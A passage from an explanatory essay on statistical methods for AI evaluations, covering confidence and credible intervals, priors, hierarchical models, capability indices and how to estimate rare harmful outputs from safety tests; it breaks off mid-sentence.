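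Both of these readings are correct, but neither gives the minister the number promised in the proposal. They do help readers avoid a common mistake in comparing models. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 74 of a separate 100. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.035, even though the models' Wilson intervals, about 50% to 69% and 65% to 82%, overlap. A reader who looks only at the overlap may conclude that the difference could easily be luck. Greenland and colleagues list this inference among the common misinterpretations, along with the belief that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the present interval. For two identical studies with bell-shaped errors, the chance that the second estimate falls inside the first interval is only 83%.

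### When a test is small

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the Anthropic paper that encouraged developers to report confidence intervals, relied on the normal approximation. This approximation comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. But many current benchmarks are small. The AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems, and FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

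Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the approximation does on small tests. They simulated evaluations with known true rates, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this set of 80,000 tests five times.

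Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as a reader would expect. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators calculate by repeatedly resampling their results, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior both did well at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model on independent questions.

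Many of the problems with the normal approximation occur at extreme scores. A model that answers every question correctly has an observed rate of 100% and an estimated standard error of zero, so the approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is about 84% to 100%. Scores near the extremes can produce impossible limits. For a model that solves 3 of 20 tasks, the normal approximation gives a lower limit slightly below zero.

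When true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, every possible score is equally likely. With three questions, half of all simulated tests end in a score of zero or three, which gives a zero-width interval that can never contain the true rate. With 100 questions, the two extreme scores make up only about 2% of tests, but they still account for most of the gap between 95% and 92.5%. The approximation is thus much more reliable for a model that solves 15 of 40 tasks than for one that almost never gives a harmful answer. Safety tests often produce no failures, and when this happens the upper limit matters most and the prior can matter a great deal.

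The simulation also gave the Bayesian interval an advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumed as its prior. A 95% credible interval must then contain the true rate 95% of the time, so the result shows little more than that the code was correct. The Wilson interval had no such advantage, so its good performance is more informative.

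They did check what happened when the assumption was wrong. They kept the flat prior but drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The credible intervals were then too wide for small tests, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Fixing the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% gave much the same result. This is reassuring about flat priors, because an interval that is too wide does not overstate what the evaluators know. But they did not test a narrow prior centred on the wrong rate.

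The Bayesian method had a clearer advantage when questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller had recommended correcting the standard error for this, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals still contained the true value too rarely on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every test size. They knew of no ready-made frequentist method that did the same. Here too, the simulated passages varied in difficulty in the way the Bayesian model assumed, so its coverage could be worse on real passages.

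### Accuracy on which questions?

A confidence interval can have the right coverage for a quantity other than the one of interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this problem in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The true rate in the running example is a generalized accuracy because it concerns unlimited tasks of the kind tested.

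Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals because generalized accuracy has an additional source of uncertainty. Both are uncertain because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark's developers might have written easier or harder questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 15 of 40 tasks and always fails the other 25. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 37.5%, but the interval for its accuracy on similar tasks still runs from about 24% to 53%.

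Suppose the model solves 20 of the tasks three times out of four and never solves the other 20, and the evaluators run every task ten times. The average is again 37.5%. A 95% interval for benchmark accuracy extends about 3 percentage points either side of that, while one for generalized accuracy extends about 12. An evaluator could honestly publish either, but a minister who saw only the first would think the test had shown far more than it had. If the evaluators treated the 400 runs as 400 different tasks, they would get an interval of about 5 points either side, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

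Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, the usual formula, which treats each question as one independent result, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, although evaluators can get narrower intervals by running each question more than once. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that a new model beats an old one on the benchmark without having good evidence that it would also do better on similar questions.

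The report also describes how generalized linear mixed models can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy further. This method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so results from all 22 AI models help to identify which questions are hard. It requires more assumptions than a simple average, but evaluators can check some of those assumptions against the data.

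Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their performance on the table problems varied less between runs but more between questions than on the logic task. To narrow the interval for generalized accuracy on the table problems, evaluators would therefore gain less from rerunning existing questions and would need to write new ones.

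## How a posterior probability is computed from test results

To calculate a p-value or a confidence interval, evaluators assume a true success rate and work out how often a test would give various results. The minister needs them to infer the true rate from the result, 15 successes in 40 tasks. They can do this with Bayes' rule if they start with a prior.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose evaluators give 40 tasks each to 500 dangerous models with a true rate of 50% and 500 safe ones with a true rate of 40%. A dangerous model has a 3.7% chance of solving exactly 15 tasks, so about 18 of the 500 will do so. A safe model has a 12.3% chance, so about 61 will. That makes 79 models with a score of 15, of which 18, or 23%, are dangerous. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written as a formula:

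P(dangerous | 15 successes) = P(15 successes | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(15 successes)

The vertical bar means "given". The prior, P(dangerous), is 0.5. The overall probability of 15 successes is 0.080, the average of 0.037 and 0.123. The posterior probability is 0.037 × 0.5 / 0.080, or 0.23. Even frequentists accept this calculation, because the prior is the share of real models that are dangerous, which somebody could count.

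In the running example there is one model, and its true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the evaluators apply the rule to every possible rate at once. If r is the true rate, the probability of 15 successes and 25 failures is proportional to

r¹⁵ × (1 − r)²⁵

A flat prior gives every rate the same weight, so this expression alone determines the shape of the posterior. The curve is highest at 37.5%, the observed rate, and is about 3.5 times lower at 50% and about 60 times lower at 60%. The evaluators then rescale the curve so that the total area under it is 1. The area over any range of rates is then the probability that the true rate lies in that range.

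Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is the curve proportional to r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1), so the posterior here is Beta(16, 26). The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), and each success adds 1 to a while each failure adds 1 to b. If the evaluators later ran ten more tasks and the model solved four, the posterior would become Beta(20, 32), the same as if they had analysed all 50 tasks together.

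The area above 50% is the probability that the model is over the threshold. When a Beta distribution's parameters are whole numbers, this area can be calculated from coin-toss probabilities. For Beta(16, 26), it equals the chance of 15 or fewer heads in 41 tosses of a fair coin. About 129 billion of the 2.2 trillion possible sequences have 15 or fewer heads, which is 5.9%. The p-value of 0.077 was the chance of 15 or fewer heads in 40 tosses, so the extra toss accounts for the difference between 0.077 and 0.059.

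### What the evaluators can read off the curve

The same curve gives the probability of exceeding any other threshold.

| Threshold | Posterior probability that the true rate is higher |
|---|---|
| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 45% | 18% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 55% | 1.4% |

This is useful when readers disagree about the threshold. A minister who thinks a 50% threshold is too lax can look up 40% instead and find a 39% probability that the model exceeds it.

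To get a 95% credible interval, evaluators usually cut off 2.5% of the area under the curve at each end, which leaves a range of about 24% to 53%. Some prefer the highest-density interval, the shortest range that contains 95% of the area, but the two hardly differ for a curve this symmetric. A reader who accepts the prior may say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the credible interval. The interval includes rates between 50% and 53%, but under the flat prior the probability that the true rate lies there is only a little over 3%.

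To compare two models, a computer draws a random rate from each model's curve, with likelier rates drawn more often, and records which is higher. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the share of draws in which one model's rate is higher gives the probability that its true rate is higher. In the earlier example, one model solved 60 of 100 tasks and the other solved 74 of a separate 100. With flat priors, the second model has the higher true rate with a probability of about 98%, even though the two intervals overlap. Evaluators can use the same draws to estimate how large the difference is. The second model is better by at least five percentage points with a probability of about 91%, and by at least ten with a probability of about 72%. A buyer choosing between two models at different prices may care more about these last two figures than the first.

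### Why large samples bring the two intervals together

With 150 successes in 400 tasks, the observed rate is still 37.5%, and the Wilson confidence interval and the flat-prior credible interval both run from about 33% to 42%. With enough tasks, other smooth priors also give nearly the same interval. A posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data, and as tasks accumulate, that probability becomes a narrow peak around the observed rate. Any smooth prior is almost level across a narrow enough peak, so multiplying by it barely changes the peak's shape. The peak also approaches a bell curve whose standard deviation is the ordinary standard error, so its middle 95% approaches the normal-approximation confidence interval.

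How many tasks this takes depends on the prior. A prior that counts for as much as 20 earlier tasks supplies a third of the total information when there are 40 new tasks, and half a percent when there are 4,000. The argument also fails for a prior that puts a lump of probability on one exact value, as Berger and Sellke's did, because such a prior is not smooth at that value. The peak needs many more tasks to become bell-shaped when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, as it is in many safety tests.

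So the choice of interval matters least for large question-and-answer benchmarks and most for expensive agent tests. *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that solving a single agentic task often costs hundreds of dollars in model usage. Evaluators who cannot afford more tasks can instead get more information by using results from related tasks.

### Tasks in groups

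Suppose the 40 dangerous tasks come from four domains, ten from each, and the model solves 7, 4, 3 and 1 of them. The evaluators could analyse each domain alone and report 70%, 40%, 30% and 10%, but with so few tasks per domain, some of the spread is luck. They could instead pool the domains and report 37.5% for all four, but a model may well be better at some kinds of task than others.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between these. It assumes that the domains' true rates are scattered around a common average, and it estimates both the average and the scatter from the data. It then moves each domain's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the domain has few tasks or when the domains seem similar. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or borrowing strength. In a simple version of the calculation, the four estimates become about 60%, 39%, 32% and 18%.

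Pooling also changes the threshold probabilities. With a flat prior and no pooling, the probability that the true success rate is above 50% in the domain with seven successes is 89%. With pooling, it is about 78%. This correction is right if the evaluators had no reason beforehand to single out the domain. If they knew that the developer had trained the model heavily on that domain's material, pooling would lower the one estimate that should worry them.

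*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. Evaluation data often have several levels: repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subdomain, subdomains within a domain, and several AI models answering the same questions. HiBayES estimates all the levels together. For each attempt, it adds up effects, such as one for the AI model, one for the domain and one for the amount of reasoning the model may do, and a standard formula converts the sum into a probability of success. Luettgau and colleagues say the estimates remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider t-tests, the textbook method for comparing two averages, unreliable.

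The institute tried HiBayES in three settings. In the first, one AI model took several benchmarks with different numbers of questions, and HiBayES estimated its performance on each and overall. The second compared two AI models across subdomains, and the estimated differences were similar to those from t-tests. The third used GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, where AI models solved some tasks every time and others never. A version of the statistical model that allowed for such extremes fitted the data better than the ordinary one. More reasoning effort improved performance for some of the AI models but not all.

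These results favour hierarchical models more than Bayesian statistics. The main comparison is with t-tests on averaged data, and averaging discards the data's structure. Luettgau and colleagues' flowchart for choosing a method includes a frequentist hierarchical model for evaluators who don't want to incorporate prior knowledge. NIST's mixed models are similar. The Bayesian version does have an advantage on small tests with grouped questions, as Bowyer and colleagues found.

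Luettgau and colleagues argue directly for threshold probabilities. They imagine a framework that sets the point of concern at 25% correct answers, ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky, and conclude that evaluators need probabilistic criteria. With 40 tasks and a flat prior, the probability that a model's true success rate is above 25% is about 40% if it solves 9 tasks, 55% if it solves 10 and 68% if it solves 11. One more success therefore changes the probability gradually rather than switching the verdict from safe to dangerous. In the worked examples, however, the institute reports averages with 95% credible intervals. The threshold probability can be calculated from the posterior, but a reader who has only the interval can't recover it exactly.

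### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The most prominent public use of Bayesian methods in AI evaluation is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A plain average would not work, because models take different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from educational testing, where students who sat different exams also need comparable marks. It assumes that

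expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML goes from 39% to 59%, and on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level better, but it is less useful for models far above or below it, which all score near 100% or near 0%.

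In 2026 Epoch switched to estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with Bayesian methods. The priors on capability and difficulty are uniform from −50 to 50 on an internal scale, a range wide enough that the data mostly determine the estimates. The slopes have a hierarchical prior, so each benchmark's slope estimate also depends on results from the other benchmarks. Epoch uses no information about a model's release date, developer or computing budget. A program generates thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible values for every model and benchmark. A model's published score is the average of its draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

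The internal scale has no natural units, so Epoch stretches and shifts every draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition, but Epoch knows the two models' abilities no more precisely than those of other well-tested models. An interval for any other model describes its position relative to these two anchors, and the further a model is from both, the more an error in the estimated gap between them matters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5 and so further from it than the 20 points between the anchors. If the gap between the anchors were 5% smaller on the internal scale, with everything else unchanged, those 24 points would become about 25.

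*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. Epoch AI has published a score of 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 90% interval of 142.6 to 147.3, and 147.1 for o3, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, and a reader who has only the intervals cannot tell how likely it is that o3 is the more capable model. If the errors in the two scores were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the probability would be about 92%. But the scores share some sources of error. If a benchmark that both models took is harder than Epoch thinks, both models are more capable than their scores indicate, and the comparison between them hardly changes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability would be about 97%. With the Bayesian model,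 Epoch doesn't have to guess the correlation, because each draw contains a value for both models and the probability is the share of draws in which o3 is ahead.

A posterior also depends on assumptions other than the prior. Epoch treats scores as draws from a Beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index. It could, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula places a model with an expected score of 99.9% about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but a model with an expected score of 99% only about 22 points above. Other benchmark results limit the effect, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The cut-off can still move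 the estimates for the strongest models, which regulators watch most closely.

Epoch publishes an interval but not the probability that a model exceeds a given threshold. It could easily compute that probability as the share of draws in which the model scores above, say, 170. Nobody has yet tied a legal or voluntary threshold to such a number, which would measure general capability rather than danger.

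### Rankings, capability bands and refusals

Three research proposals come closer to answering the minister's question. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k, a popular measure of the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts. Estimates of pass@k are unstable when evaluators can run only a few attempts. Under the proposed method, evaluators run each question several times and put each answer in a category, such as correct, partly correct or refused. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories, and evaluators again update it by adding counts. Exact formulas then give the average score and its uncertainty.

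Hariri and colleagues tested how many attempts per question it took for a ranking of 11 models to settle into the order it had after 80 attempts. On HMMT, a mathematics contest, their method took about 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On another contest, BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On the 2025 AIME, the order still hadn't settled at 80 attempts.

However, Hariri and colleagues prove that with a flat prior, the method always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores. The faster convergence is therefore an argument for using averages rather than pass@k, and the Bayesian part supplies the uncertainty estimates. The test also favours averages, because the final ranking it uses as the standard is based on average scores. Someone worried about an attacker who can try a dangerous request ten times may have good reason to care about pass@10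 instead.

For decisions, the method mainly gives the probability that two models are ranked in the right order. In a simulation with 30 questions, one artificial model had a true average of 60.8% and another 62.1%. After 80 attempts at each question, the ranking was right 83.7% of the time, and it took about 199 attempts to reach 95% confidence. Hariri and colleagues do not calculate the probability that a model exceeds a fixed threshold, and using their method for that would require care because it gives each question its own flat prior. Together, these priors amount to a fairly strong assumption that the average over many questions is near 50%. For 15 successes in 40 tasks with one attempt each, the method gives an average of 46% and about a 13% probability of exceeding 50%, more than twice the probability from a flat prior on the overall rate. The effect almost disappears with dozens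 of attempts per question. The result also describes accuracy only on the benchmark's own questions.

*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* calculates threshold probabilities using other models as the thresholds. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent chose six OpenAI models as anchors and ran each one ten times on 50 questions. The anchors' success rates ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1. The anchors divide the scale into seven bands, from "below GPT-3.5 Turbo" to "above o1", and a wider band gets a higher prior probability. A new model then answers the questions, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs in each band. The result depends on which questions the model solves as well as how many, because solving a question that only the best anchors solve is stronger evidence of ability than solving one that nearly all of them solve.

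With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely band for each of five test models still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, DeepSeek-R1's most likely band had a probability below 50%. Adding up the probabilities of the bands above an anchor gives the probability that the new model is better than that anchor, which could be useful to a regulator who has already decided that one existing model needs safeguards. But nobody knew the test models' true positions independently, so the experiment could not show whether a band with a 65% probability is the right one 65% of the time. The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If a model's successes on similar questions are correlated, the probabilities will be too close to 0% or 100%.

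*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the proposal in this debate because it starts from a numerical threshold. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, repeating each one many times. They assigned each request's refusal rate a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which makes rates near 0% and 100% more likely than those in between, and then calculated the probability that each rate exceeds 95%. Under that prior, ten refusals in ten attempts give a probability of about 70%, 50 in 50 give about 98%, and 49 in 50 give about 84%.

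These give a probability for every possible number of requests that pass the 95% standard. They can also be used to estimate the refusal rate for the worst request, the harmful request that the model refuses least often. That rate was below 2% with a probability of 0.9, so an attacker who found the request would succeed on almost every attempt. One such request would barely change the average refusal rate over 100 requests.

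The work also includes a method for choosing which prompt to repeat next based on the results so far, and a 2026 revision adds agent benchmarks. On 27 GAIA questions, a single run gave 17 correct answers, but the most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was 6. Longjohn and colleagues take this as a sign that single runs overstate reliability. Part of the difference arises because the two counts measure different things. A model with a 60% success rate on every question would get about 16 right in one run and have none above 90%. The gap is smaller when average success rates are compared, with 63% correct in the single run and an estimated average of 54%. As in the method of Hariri and colleagues, the probabilities cover only the prompts in the test. A regulator could use them to enforce a rule that a model must refuse at least 98 of a test's 100 requests at least 95%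 of the time, but not to estimate how the model would respond to requests outside the test.

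## Where the prior comes from and how much it decides

The 6% probability that the model in the running example is over the threshold assumes a flat prior, and few people who know AI models would start from one. An expert who had seen similar models solve about 60% of such tasks might choose Beta(12, 8), which averages 60% and carries as much weight as 20 earlier tasks. A second expert, who thought these tasks much harder than those earlier models had faced, might choose Beta(4, 16), which has the same weight but averages 20%. Both then update on the 15 successes and 25 failures.

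| Prior | Average true rate, before and after the test | Probability of exceeding 50% before the test | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50%, then 38% | 50% | 5.9% |
| First expert, Beta(12, 8) | 60%, then 45% | 82% | 22% |
| Second expert, Beta(4, 16) | 20%, then 32% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two experts' final probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100. The second expert's probability hardly moved, even though the model did better than this expert expected. The better result made high rates more plausible, but the extra data also made the expert surer of the rate, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

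The result doesn't show that either expert was wrong. The first would have expected about 24 successes and the second about 8, and the observed 15 is 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations from each. More tasks would resolve their disagreement. If the model solved 150 of 400, both experts would put the probability that its success rate exceeds 50% below one in 10,000.

### No harmful output in 300 trials

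Adding tasks helps much less when the harm is rare. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at a true rate of one harmful answer per 1,000 dangerous requests. Evaluators make 300 independent requests and get no harmful answers.

If the true rate is r, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls as r rises. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of r at which that chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. With 300 trials, the limit is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximations.

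This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

The regulator wants to know about a rate of 0.1%, though, and the limit is ten times higher. A Bayesian can give the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, but that probability depends heavily on the prior.

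| Prior | Probability of a true rate below 0.1% before the test | Probability after 0 in 300 | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys's prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 56% | 0.6% |
| Half on "the model never does this", half flat | 50% | 99.8% | 0% |

Jeffreys's prior, which favours rates near 0% and 100%, comes from a rule he designed to give the same answer whatever scale evaluators use to measure the rate. Under the third prior, either the model never produces the harm, which makes a clean result certain, or every rate is equally likely. In the second case, every count from 0 to 300 is equally likely, so a clean result has a 1 in 301 chance. After a clean result, the odds are therefore 301 to 1 that the model never produces the harm, a probability of 99.7%. Adding the small chance that the rate is above zero but below 0.1% gives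 a 99.8% probability that the rate is below 0.1%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in medicine. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused about 1.5 per 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. So-called noninformative priors, which are meant to express no opinion, gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues concluded that these priors do express an opinion in this case. The symmetric ones put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. They preferred a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. This prior gave an upper limit of 0.11%.

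### Why a clean result leaves the prior in charge

A model with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a harmful answer. That chance is 74% at a rate of 0.1%, 97% at 0.01%, and 100% at zero. The test therefore separates 1% from 0.1% quite well, but can hardly separate 0.1% from zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each rate by the corresponding chance. Below 0.1% these chances are all nearly the same, so the posterior keeps roughly the same shape as the prior there.

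*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials are needed for a model with a given harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful results. The number is 299 for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examined have enough items for the 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, has too few for 0.1%. These calculations assume independent trials, but test developers often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones.

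Evaluators sometimes defend a prior as weak, meaning that it counts for only a few tasks. That defence works for ordinary success rates. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that a few attempts per prompt were enough to estimate reliability across a benchmark without making the estimate more sensitive to the prior. But the defence fails for rare harms, because two equally weak priors can lead to very different conclusions. After 300 clean trials, a prior worth two tasks with an average of 50%, which is the flat prior, gives a 26% probability that the harm rate is below the threshold. A prior worth two tasks with an average of 0.1% gives 99.8%, because it put about 99% of its probability below the threshold before any trials were run.

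### The developer's interest in the answer

The strongest practical objection to published posteriors is that the developer usually runs the tests, writes the report and profits from a release. If the choice of prior can move the headline figure from 26% to 99.8%, the developer can choose that figure without lying. A company that has trained a model to refuse a class of requests may sincerely think there is an even chance that the model never complies. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, an overview for doctors, similarly warns that a careless reading of earlier studies can push a prior too far towards benefit or harm.

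Even if developers had to use a noninformative prior, their choice of prior could still change the result substantially. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, a tutorial, lists four Beta priors that could all count as noninformative for a success rate. After 0 in 300, they give probabilities of 26%, 56%, 70% and 99.9% that the true rate is below 0.1%. The last comes from Beta(0.001, 0.001), which puts almost half its probability very close to zero. A developer could choose that prior and cite the tutorial to support calling it standard.

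Kaur thinks no reform of method can resolve the conflict of interest and recommends independent evaluation. Independence removes the motive, but an independent evaluator with 300 clean trials still has to choose between 26% and 99.8%.

### Results from earlier models

One reply is to take the prior from data. Drug companies already do this in some trials. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), describes one that used results from an earlier trial of the same product. An AI evaluator could use the previous model's results on the same test.

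It is hard to decide how much an old result should count. Suppose the previous model gave no harmful answers in 3,000 trials. If the evaluators start from a flat prior and treat those trials as if the new model had taken them, the probability that the new model's rate is below 0.1% is 96%. If they count each old trial as a tenth of a new one, the probability is 45%. The developer now benefits from choosing a favorable discount rather than a favorable prior, although outsiders can at least check the 3,000 trials.

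Past results do not always improve predictions. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, built priors from 17.7 million public evaluation results. They based each prior on the model's own average on other benchmarks or, if they had none, on the overall average of about 51%. They gave this history the weight of two tasks and predicted how AI systems would do on new benchmarks as up to 31 results came in. They scored the predictions by average squared error, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

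Over 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the historical priors scored 0.2003, where lower is better. A prior centred on 50%, with the same weight but no history, scored 0.1996. Giving the history more weight worsened the score to 0.209 at a weight of eight tasks and 0.229 at a weight of 32. Once all 31 results were in, the prior average had little effect, and moving it from 10% to 90% changed the prediction by less than five percentage points.

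This counts against borrowing from whatever results are available. It is weaker evidence against borrowing from a predecessor's results on the same test, because Ergun and colleagues deliberately excluded related benchmarks and had only the overall average to use for 46 of the 79 pairings. Their success rates were also mostly far from zero, where new data soon outweigh a weak prior.

### Regulators, experts and sensitivity tables

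A regulator could set one prior before any test and apply it to every developer. In medicine, a sceptical prior is concentrated around "no effect", so a company needs good data to overcome it. For AI safety, the sceptical assumption would be that the model is over the threshold. Setting the prior in advance would stop developers from choosing one that favours their own models, and the regulator could publish its reasons before testing begins.

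The regulator still has to decide how sceptical a prior to require. The flat prior is extremely sceptical that a harm is rare, since it gives odds of 999 to 1 that the rate is above 0.1%. If the regulator required that prior and asked for a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need just under 3,000 clean trials, almost exactly what the confidence limit requires. The posterior would be easier to state in plain words, but it would not reduce the testing needed. A less sceptical prior would require fewer trials, and developers would lobby for one.

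Another safeguard is to check whether the prior conflicts with the data. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a review, recommends formal tests for such conflict, compulsory reanalysis under sceptical priors, and rules agreed beforehand for what to do if the two disagree. The tests for conflict would not help here. An optimistic prior predicts a clean result, so 300 clean trials can never show that the prior is too optimistic.

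Regulators could also ask several experts, though many of the people who know the models best work for the companies that sell them. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes the usual procedure, in which a statistician asks each expert for a few summaries, such as a median and some percentiles, and fits a distribution to the answers. Structured methods such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework limit some individual biases, but they don't make the experts agree, and averaging can hide the disagreement. If a statistician gave equal weight to the two experts at the start of this section, the combined probability that the model exceeds 50% would be about 10% after the test. A minister who saw only the 10% would not learn that one expert put the probability at 22% and the other at 0.2%.

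A sensitivity table, which lists the posterior under several priors, would show the minister whether the choice of prior changes the decision. If the minister would tolerate a 25% risk, all three priors in the running example lead to the same decision, so the choice among them doesn't matter. If the limit is 5%, they lead to different decisions, and the test was too small to settle the question. For 0 in 300, a range of 26% to 99.8% reflects the uncertainty but gives little guidance. A developer could also narrow the range by leaving out unfavorable rows.

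In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues start from a set of priors, because they regard the choice of any single prior as often controversial, and report the resulting range of posteriors. They also report the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. After 300 trials without a failure, the probability that the next 300 will also have none is 50% under the flat prior, 71% under Jeffreys's and 99.8% under the prior that puts half its weight on the model never failing.

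### The worst prior that fits the agreed facts

Conservative Bayesian inference takes the most pessimistic end of such a range. Lorenzo Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed it for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where a single failure can be disastrous and tests seldom produce one. An assessor needs to supply only a few facts that the parties can agree on, not a whole prior distribution. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those facts gives the least favourable answer.

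Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Their main agreed fact is a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. (They also assume that the rate can't be lower than some tiny floor.) The claim to be tested is that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p. After n trials without failure, the worst prior has only two points. It puts all of θ exactly at the goal, the highest rate that still meets it, and everything else just above p, where a failing system is hardest to tell from a safe one. The confidence in the claim is then at least

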